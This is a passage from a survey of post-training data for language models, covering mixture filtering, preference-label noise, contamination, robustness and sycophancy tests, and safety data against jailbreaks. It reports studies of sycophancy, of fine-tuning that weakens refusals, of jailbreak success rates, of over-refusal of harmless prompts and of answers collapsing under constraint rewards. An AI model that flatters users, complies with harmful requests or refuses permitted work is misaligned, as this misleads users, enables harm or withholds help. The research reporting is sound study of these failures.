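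About 11% of Tülu 3's prompts were rated poor or very poor, rising to 27% in its few multi-turn conversations. Unclear prompts usually came with low-scoring responses in single-turn examples, but in longer conversations a later turn often cleared up the confusion.

The labels depend on the judge. On a sample of 30,000 examples from each dataset, Qwen2 72B rated far more prompts "excellent" than Llama did. Four of the researchers checked 100 examples between them and agreed exactly with Llama on 91% of prompt ratings and 93% of response ratings. However, they drew those examples from their finished mixture, which contains only prompts that Llama had rated good or excellent, so the check provides little evidence about whether Llama was right to reject the others.

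Some labels look wrong. Llama tagged 95% of Tülu 3 as English, although 10% of the labelled examples come from Aya, a multilingual collection. Both figures can be right only if more than half of the Aya examples are in English. A safety classifier also flagged a request for help building a casino game as a non-violent crime.

### Building a smaller instruction mixture

Djuhera and colleagues used the labels to build a mixture called TuluTalk:

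1. Keep conversations with an excellent prompt and a response score of 5, and single-turn examples with an excellent prompt and an above-median response score.
2. Find the types of task whose share of the data has fallen too far.
3. For those types, add back examples that narrowly missed the cut, such as ones with a good prompt and a top-scoring response.

They first tried this on samples of about 100,000 examples from each dataset. Step 1 alone kept about 80,000 examples, but information seeking fell to 12% of the data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.3 over 14 benchmarks after training on those 80,000, and 48.6 after steps 2 and 3 had restored 3,000 examples. Training on the unfiltered SmolTalk sample gave a higher average, 48.9. That sample was somewhat larger, but the result still shows that examples with better labels don't necessarily make a better training set.

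Applied to the full datasets, the method produced 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk.

| Student | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 47.68 | 47.85 | 48.34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.67 | 47.61 | 48.94 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 35.16 | 35.49 | 35.89 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.45 | 31.92 | 32.68 |

TuluTalk did best with all five student models, which would be unlikely if it had no advantage. But its lead over the better of the two original datasets was only 0.2 to 0.5 points, not much more than the variation between random seeds in Tülu 3's tests.

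Which original dataset worked better also depended on the student model. SmolTalk worked better for Llama and the SmolLM models, and Tülu 3 worked better for the Qwen models. No one could have predicted this from the labels, because they were the same for every student.

Simply merging the two datasets gave 1.98 million examples. Despite the extra data, Llama trained on the merged set averaged 50.74, lower than when it was trained on SmolTalk alone. The study included no model trained on 808,000 examples drawn at random from the merged set, so the results don't show how much of TuluTalk's advantage came from the labels.

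Once labeling is counted, the smaller mixture also saves less computation than it seems to. Training Llama on TuluTalk took 34 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> operations), 6 to 8 fewer than training on either original. By a rough estimate, having a 70-billion-parameter model read both datasets once takes more than 100 exaFLOPs. Other developers can reuse the public labels without repeating that computation.

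### Five preference datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, inspected five public DPO datasets:

- Tülu 3's preference pairs
- UltraFeedback
- ORPO, a mixture of about 44,000 pairs from other public sources
- HelpSteer2, which has human ratings
- Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected program is a version of the chosen one with bugs added

An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, it gave the response labelled "chosen" the higher score only 70–80% of the time. Agreement was higher for the code pairs, probably because a deliberate bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful answer.

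A stored label can be correct even when a reward model disagrees with it. Suppose 90% of the labels are right, the reward model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The label and the model agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. Discarding the other 26% would raise the share of correct labels from 90% to 97%, but it would remove more than twice as many correct labels (18% of all pairs) as wrong ones (8%).

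The errors may not be independent either. Djuhera and colleagues call the reward model independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback. Some disputed pairs may also have no correct order, because UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses the same score.

Removing the disputed pairs helped in all ten tests, which covered the five datasets and two students, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Averages over 14 benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though the students trained on fewer pairs. The tests did not include removing the same number of pairs at random for comparison, but the consistent gains are good evidence that the disputed pairs were less useful than the rest.

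Choosing pairs by the size of the score gap worked less well. On a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, keeping only pairs whose order the reward model confirmed raised Llama's average by 0.7 points, while keeping only those with large gaps lowered it by 1.1.

### UltraMix

The same study combined the five datasets into a mixture of 190,000 pairs called UltraMix. The filters removed:

- pairs with unclear or very easy prompts
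- pairs whose order the reward model disputed
- pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset, or the bottom 80% for code
- duplicate prompts

The researchers then added back some maths, coding, information-seeking and reasoning pairs. About 81% of UltraMix comes from Tülu 3's pairs, so it is largely a filtered version of that dataset.

| Student | Before DPO | Tülu 3's pairs | UltraMix |
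|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| Instella 3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 38.7 |

UltraMix is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's preference data, but every student scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with it. These gains are larger and more convincing than TuluTalk's. For Llama, removing the disputed pairs from Tülu 3's data accounts for about half of the improvement.

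The cause of the remaining gain is less clear. Some of it may come from dropping weak chosen responses, which would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of chosen responses matters. Djuhera and colleagues attribute much of the final improvement to adding 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs. But according to their figures for the mixture's composition, that step also replaced about 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs with pairs from Tülu 3.

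Neither TuluTalk nor UltraMix was tested on open-ended chat. All 14 benchmarks have automatic scoring, and IFEval is the only one that tests instruction following directly.

### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

Inspection works best when a record contains two parts that contradict each other. For each response, UltraFeedback stores GPT-4's overall score out of 10, along with a written critique and scores for four aspects. In 2023, the data-labelling company Argilla sorted the responses by overall score and found that some with a perfect 10 had very negative critiques.

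The original release contained 2,628 responses with a score of 10, and many of them should have had a 1. Cui and colleagues corrected these using the average of the aspect scores:

- If the average was 2 or less, they changed the overall score to 1.
- If it was above 4, they left the score at 10.
- Otherwise, they had the response scored again on the basis of the original critique.

Only about 1% of responses had a score of 10, but each prompt has four responses, so the error could have affected up to 4% of prompts. If a developer selects the chosen response by highest overall score, the model can be trained to imitate one of the worst answers. Pairs built from the aspect scores are unaffected.

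Finding and fixing this error required no model training, but measuring its effect would require training on both versions of the dataset. As a rough guide, reversing a random 10% of UltraFeedback's labels clearly weakened the student model in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The scoring error affected fewer pairs, but it may have reversed some of the clearest ones.

### Reworded test questions

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for word sequences that appear in both the training data and a test. This misses questions that a model has reworded. Here is an invented example:

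| | Text |
|---|---|
| Test question | A farmer has 12 crates with 8 melons in each crate. He sells 30 melons. How many melons are left? |
| Training question | Each of 12 boxes holds 8 melons. After 30 are sold, how many remain? |

Both questions have the same numbers, the same steps and the same answer, 66. They share no sequence longer than two words, so the eight-token rule used for Tülu 3 and the ten-word rule used for SmolTalk would both miss the match.

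Synthetic data is particularly prone to benchmark contamination. The teacher model's training data may have included the test, and many generation methods prompt the teacher to rewrite existing questions. Exact matching alone found heavy overlap between SmolTalk's constraint data and IFEval, and the examples that passed this check may still have included reworded IFEval prompts.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how much training on reworded test questions can inflate scores. Llama 2 13B trained this way scored about as well as GPT-4 on MMLU. Their detection method uses embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test question, then asks a strong language model whether any of them is the same question in different words. They found reworded versions of about 13% of HumanEval problems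 in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic coding dataset.

Contamination can also come from a dataset's prompt sources. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from TruthfulQA, one of the 14 benchmarks in the UltraMix study. The overlap doesn't seem to have had much effect in that study. Training on UltraFeedback raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 3.4 points, while training on the code pairs, which contain no TruthfulQA questions, raised it by 9.3. Inspection can reveal an overlap, but estimating its effect on scores requires a comparison like this one.

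### Which models wrote the data

Many public datasets reuse older ones, so a single download can contain outputs from several generations of teacher models. SmolTalk includes part of OpenHermes 2.5, and Tülu 3's preference data includes UltraFeedback prompts. Djuhera and colleagues note that Tülu 3's preference data lacks detailed information about individual examples. This makes it hard to remove a particular kind of example later.

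| Dataset | Year | Main models that wrote responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2023 | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 17 models, including GPT-4 and Llama models |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| SmolTalk | 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 2025 | QwQ 32B |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 |

The table suggests a move from American to Chinese teachers, and a broader count supports this. In October 2026, the data-visualisation site Voronoi published a chart covering 27 widely used open post-training datasets. American models generated 82% of the rows released in 2023, and Chinese models generated 98% of those released in 2025. The shift happened mainly because DeepSeek-R1 became the usual teacher for reasoning data.

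The percentages are rough because a row can be an instruction, a completion or a long piece of reasoning, and because one or two large datasets dominate each year. Without the largest dataset of 2025, NVIDIA's Nemotron, the Chinese share falls to 88%. Counting datasets instead of rows reduces the effect of size, and by that count 9 of the 11 datasets from 2025 used Chinese teachers. Neither count measures who published the data; NVIDIA, for example, is an American company.

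Licensing probably contributed to the change. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, which is one reason Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research. Meta's Llama 3 licence didn't allow developers to use the model's output to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence did, but required the new model's name to begin with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed distillation. R1 also showed its full reasoning, while OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model.

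A dataset's licence doesn't settle how its text may be used, because the terms of the teacher model that generated it may also apply. It is less clear whether those terms bind someone who downloaded the dataset but never agreed to them. Inspection can identify the teacher if the records name it, but some datasets don't disclose their teacher.

### The shortage of open tasks

Instruction data for chat needs only a prompt and a response. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) lists four parts that a task needs to be usable for training an agent through reinforcement learning: a world to act in, a goal, tools, and a grader that checks the result. The web contains a huge supply of documents for pretraining, but few tasks recorded in this form.

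Software comes closest, because programmers store old versions of their code, descriptions of problems and automatic tests. Even so, little of it is usable. Hall traces what happened when researchers built SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Proposed code changes from 12 Python projects | About 90,000 |
| Accepted changes with a linked problem and a changed test | 11,407 |
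| Tasks that could be run | 2,294 |

OpenAI then hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the remaining tasks. They flagged more than two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults. If the rest were similar, fewer than 1% of the original changes produced a sound task. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 tasks OpenAI had approved were broken.

Filtering cannot fix this shortage, because often nobody wrote down the missing goal or test. Hall therefore compares building such tasks to manufacturing rather than curation.

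## Tests of robustness to new wording and new constraints

A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail when a user words the same request differently. Robustness here means maintaining performance when a request has new wording, belongs to an unfamiliar kind of task or includes a misleading cue, such as a user's mistaken opinion. Jailbreaks, deliberate attempts to defeat a model's refusals, are a separate problem.

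### New wording

In an early test, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) compared phrasings from each model's training data with 319 instructions written by 36 graduate students. The instructions were for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of language and reasoning tasks. The figures are average accuracies over four groups of tasks, except in the last column, which covers only one group, sorting texts into several categories.

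| Model | Familiar wording | New wording | Drop | Drop in sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 14.0 |

These drops average 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives an average above five. The Alpaca models, the only ones here trained on synthetic instructions, lost the most. But about two-thirds of their loss comes from the sorting tasks, and on the other three task groups they lost about as much as the other models. The table is therefore weak evidence that synthetic data makes models more sensitive to wording.

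The performance gap between familiar and new wording stayed about the same in Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. On seven datasets, the 11B model did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct instruction in new words. The wrong instructions asked for the right output format, so the model may have taken the format from the instruction and guessed the task from the example.

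The obvious remedy is to train on paraphrases. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 reword about 1,000 training instructions and tried four ways of using them. Two updated the whole model, and two froze it and trained only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. One method in each pair added a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for giving different predictions when only the wording changed. The table shows accuracy on BIG-bench Lite with new wording.

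| Training on paraphrases | Flan-T5 3B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 42.9 |
| Whole model | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| Whole model, with penalty | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, with penalty | 53.7 | 46.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the paraphrases made both models worse. Penalising inconsistency while keeping the model's parameters fixed produced modest gains.

A more recent experiment, *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025), did use ordinary SFT. Choi used two commercial models to paraphrase multiple-choice questions, then trained three small models to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. The spread below is the average standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of a question, converted from Choi's logarithmic scale into percentage points.

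| Student and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B, knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

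Five of the six spreads narrowed. In maths, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, which is possible because a model that answers every wording of a question incorrectly is perfectly consistent. Llama's large gains should also be discounted because Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had been inconsistent, so almost any retraining that changed which answers it got wrong would make it look more consistent. The other two models improved less. Even after training, Llama 8B's spread on knowledge questions was well above the untrained 70B model's 10.7 points.

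Developers can also damage the training instructions on purpose, as a form of regularisation. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in 0–100% of about 123,000 instructions and left the responses unchanged. On BIG-Bench Hard with every test instruction damaged in the same ways, Qwen2.5 7B scored 50.6 after training on clean instructions and 54.8 after training on a half-damaged set. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed (56.5 and 56.7), and both models' MMLU scores were also nearly the same. The GSM8K results are hard to use because scores collapsed when a quarter of the instructions were damaged and then rose as more were, which suggests a fault in the evaluation. The other results show little harm from the noise, so a few typos in a prompt set probably don't justify much filtering.

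### Ten versions of each test prompt

Multiple-choice tests miss much of what users ask for. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval by adding nine variants of each of its 541 prompts: three rewordings, three with an extra request that doesn't affect the original constraints, and three with a changed constraint or task. A model passes a test case only if it passes every version. The paper tested 46 models.

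| Prompts that the model must pass | Qwen3 0.6B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 58.0 | 95.9 |
| Original and three rewordings | 41.4 | 90.4 |
| Original and three with an extra request | 33.3 | 86.5 |
| Original and three with a changed constraint or task | 34.2 | 88.7 |
| All ten | 22.2 | 78.4 |

Some of this fall is built into the measure, because any imperfect model will pass all ten prompts less often than a single one. If Qwen3 0.6B passed each prompt independently with a probability of 0.58, it would pass all ten 0.4% of the time. Its actual rate is higher, so its failures must cluster in particular test cases. Some variants are also harder than the original, such as one that replaces "at least 400 words" with "around 450 words". On the rewordings, which give the cleanest comparison, Qwen3 0.6B lost 29% of its score and GPT-5 lost 6%.

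Small numerical changes, such as raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610", also made many of Qwen3 8B's answers fail. The most effective remedy Dong and colleagues tried was sampling several answers and rejecting faulty ones, which lifted Qwen3 4B above Llama 3.3 70B. This requires extra computation at every request and doesn't change the training data. Because the study compares finished models, it can't show which kinds of training data make a small model more reliable.

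### Diversity and the worst answers

Wider coverage is one candidate. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, built a selection method, QDIT, that trades quality against diversity directly. It measures how well a selected subset *A* covers the whole pool *V*:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a, v)$$

For each example in the pool, the formula takes the similarity of its instruction to the closest one in the subset, then adds these up. Starting from an empty subset, QDIT repeatedly adds the example *a* with the highest value of

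$$(1-\alpha)\, d(a \mid A) + \alpha\, q(a)$$

where *d(a | A)* is the coverage that the example would add, *q(a)* is its quality score and α sets the balance. Suppose one candidate has a quality of 0.9 and adds 0.1 to coverage, and another has a quality of 0.7 and adds 0.5. Selecting on quality alone (α = 1) takes the first. At α = 0.5 the values are 0.5 and 0.6, and QDIT takes the second.

Bukharin and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples from five datasets. Claude 2 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca, and a score of 1 means as many wins as losses. The worst tenth is the 10% of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answers lowest.

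| Dataset | Average: random | Average: quality | Average: QDIT | Worst tenth: random | Worst tenth: quality | Worst tenth: QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| Mixed | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Alpaca | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dolly | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

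Selecting for diversity as well as quality improved the average in all five cases and the worst tenth in four. The paper also reports that selecting on quality alone can hurt the worst cases, since it did worse than random selection on two datasets. One of those differences is tiny (1.052 against 1.057), so the claim rests mainly on Alpaca. By the reward model's scores, quality selection improved the worst tenth on every dataset, but the same reward model had also selected the data in four of them. The firmer finding is that QDIT beat quality selection on the worst tenth in all five cases by that measure too.

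One proposed explanation is that diverse training data covers more kinds of requests. When a test prompt asked for help with a short video, the diverse subset contained a similar request and the quality subset did not. The model trained on the quality subset just repeated the user's requirements. Diversity may therefore help because fewer requests are unfamiliar to the student model, rather than because the model handles unfamiliar requests better.

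In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) distinguish three properties of synthetic data: quality (how correct and on-target the examples are), diversity (how wide a range they cover) and complexity (how difficult they are or how many parts they combine). They conclude that quality mainly helps on tests that resemble the training data, diversity mainly helps on tests that don't, and a suitable level of complexity helps on both. They also note that increasing either quality or diversity often reduces the other.

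Some of the survey's evidence is quite direct. In experiments on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of over 1,600 tasks, training on more kinds of task improved results on unseen ones, while going beyond 64 examples of each kind made little difference. However, the survey combines studies that measure diversity in different ways, and it cites one in which two such measures failed to predict results on familiar chat tasks. It also says QDIT helped on the hardest questions without raising the average, whereas the average rose on all five datasets above. The survey is a reasonable guide to what to test, but the diversity result for worst-case answers still comes mainly from a 7B base model from 2023.

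### Constraints of a new kind

Explicit constraints allow a cleaner test of unfamiliar tasks, because researchers can list exactly which constraint types a model was trained on. Tülu 3's constraint data covers the same 25 types as IFEval, so *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The paper also introduced IFTrain, a separate set of 29 types for training.

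Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret such gaps as overfitting to IFEval's constraint types. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since they also chose the new constraints to be difficult. Their training experiments are more informative. Every row below except the first two shows a model trained further from the DPO model.

| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
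|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| More DPO, on verified pairs | 79.7 | 29.3 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, same prompts | 89.7 | 30.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, full recipe | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

In the verified pairs, a program confirmed that the chosen response met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. Reinforcement learning used the same checks as its reward. With the same prompts, it beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench, a difference of four prompts out of 300. Most of its advantage was on familiar types of constraint. The pairs may also have been too easy, because the models that wrote them rarely satisfied many constraints at once. Only 2% of the fully correct answers were to prompts with five constraints.

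Training on prompts that combined several constraints improved both scores, even when the prompts had more constraints than the tests use. The range of numbers in a constraint also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range, while training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well or better. A developer who generates constraint data can vary these numbers with almost no extra effort.

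The AlpacaEval column shows that scores there fell alongside these gains. In one example, the prompt combined a maths problem about a flower shop with a minimum length and a list of required words, and the trained model only repeated the required words in bold. Rewarding answers that a reward model also scored highly restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three-quarters of the gain on new constraints.

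*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) reports the same problem with Qwen2.5 7B. After 180 steps of reinforcement learning on IFTrain, the median length of answers to held-out prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5, and after 390 steps to 18. In LIFT-Train, the paper's alternative, the model must write a document with a given outline and meet constraints on particular sections, and an LLM judge checks that each section covers the required content. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which are human-written tests, also assess content.

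| Test | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Rewarding content kept the answers from collapsing. A version without outlines also prevented this, so the outline format isn't the cause. But LIFT-Train raised the score on its own test from 42.3 to 82.2 and hardly improved any other. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training on checkable constraints clearly carries over to new checkable ones. Neither dataset has yet produced a large gain on the mixed requests that people write, and neither study trained a model below 7B.

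### Data written against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that instruction training had made it worse. Google's PaLM 8B repeated users' opinions 26% more often after such training. They wrote synthetic data to remove this one weakness:

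1. Take labelled examples from 17 public language datasets and turn each into a true or false claim, such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment".
2. Add an invented user who agrees or disagrees with the claim at random, so that the opinion says nothing about the truth.
3. Remove the opinion, ask the model about the claim, and discard the example if the model gets it wrong.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining examples, mixed with ordinary instruction data.

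The third step matters because if a model can't classify a claim as true or false, the answers will be unpredictable to it, and it can't learn that the truth is independent of the opinion.

On questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, the four models tested repeated the user's view 4.7–10% less often after this training. The other test used 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. As a control, each model first judged the sums without seeing a user's opinion, and all but the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When a user claimed the sums were right, the models tended to agree. After the training, the models with 62 and 540 billion parameters rejected the sums whatever the user said.

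The 8B model, by contrast, agreed with every wrong sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had been answering at random, which would make the filter ineffective. If a model can reliably classify 20 claims out of 100 and answers at random on the rest, about 40 of the random answers will be right, so two-thirds of the 60 claims that pass are ones it can't reliably classify. A stricter filter could test the model on each claim several times in different words, but Wei and colleagues did not try this.

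The test on sums also included only incorrect ones, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would have scored perfectly. The training and test prompts all used the same format.

Evidence from newer small models is limited and comes from preference data. Blank and colleagues' reversed preference pairs almost entirely stopped OLMo 3 7B from abandoning correct answers under pressure. This effect is far larger than the one the 2023 data had on opinions, but a model that almost never backs down may also ignore users who are right. A fair test would have to include both users who are right and users who are wrong.

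## Tests of refusals and resistance to jailbreaks

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary instruction data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even when nothing in the data is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

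| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage to Llama 2 worse, so the data is not the only cause.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used only 1,600 examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points after fine-tuning. The table covers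 the LoRA runs on seven of the models, with three random seeds each.

| Training data | Runs with weakened refusals |
|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | 18 of 21 |
| Code Alpaca | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training and 34–59% after training on one of the first three datasets. When training updated all of its parameters, it complied with 54–84%.

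Narrow task data can still be harmful, however. All three GSM8K failures came from OLMo 2 13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K, in Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where Cao and colleagues found none. Changing only the seed altered compliance by up to 26 points. Developers therefore have to test each finished model, whatever data it was trained on.

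A model that refuses less may have stopped recognising harmful requests, or it may still recognise them and comply anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each original model's internal vectors and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In every fine-tuned version, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the request about as well as they had in the original models. At the last token before the answer begins, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

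The models evidently still represented the harm, but it affected their responses less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals. The classifier results are correlations, so they don't prove that the change before the answer causes the compliance. The signal at the request was also less well preserved for prompts from unfamiliar sources, at a median of 84% in the models with weakened refusals.

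### How many safety examples are enough

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests with safe responses to the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 such pairs to 20,000 Alpaca examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of which were refusals. The main student was the LLaMA 7B base model, which had no safety training for fine-tuning to remove. After training it on the Alpaca data alone, the researchers checked 50 of its answers to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe.

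Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples (about 2–5% of the mixture) greatly reduced harmful answers without lowering scores on general benchmarks. Adding 2,000 examples of the same kind caused over-refusal. The model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

Safety examples written as questions protected less against harmful instructions than examples written as instructions or a mixture of the two.

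Preserving existing refusals seems to be harder than teaching new ones. When Qi and colleagues mixed the same safety data into GPT-3.5 Turbo's Alpaca training, the share of answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. All three were still well above the original model's 5.5%. They point out that the original refusals came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which SFT on a few examples may not match.

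### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A student that sees refusals only after prompts with alarming words or elaborate framing can learn to refuse anything that looks similar. Contrasting examples pair the same surface features with a harmless request and a helpful answer, so the student has to use the request's meaning to decide. WildJailbreak, the dataset introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has 262,000 synthetic examples in four groups:

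- 50,050 direct harmful requests, with refusals
- 50,050 direct harmless requests that mention sensitive subjects or contain alarming words, with helpful answers
- 82,728 harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks, with refusals
- 78,706 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, with helpful answers

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns of results show how often harmful requests succeeded, and the last two show how often the model refused harmless ones.

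| Safety data added | Direct harmful | WildJailbreak's jailbreaks | Human-written jailbreaks | Harmless, direct | Harmless, jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak style only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
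| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests written in jailbreak style. Including these examples almost eliminated those refusals, and only slightly more of WildJailbreak's own attacks succeeded. The examples made much less difference to refusals of direct harmless requests (10.0% against 8.8%), although the paper describes over-refusal of those requests as a problem too.

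WildJailbreak's test prompts came from the same process as its training data, so the human-written jailbreaks are a better test of whether protection extends to other attacks. Training on all four groups of data cut the success rate of the human-written jailbreaks from 66.0% to 14.0%.

The amount of safety data mattered more with WildJailbreak than in Bianchi and colleagues' *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, where a few hundred examples had to cover only direct requests. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples helped considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time. The larger dataset probably helped by covering more forms of jailbreak, which vary much more than direct requests.

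### Generating safety pairs automatically

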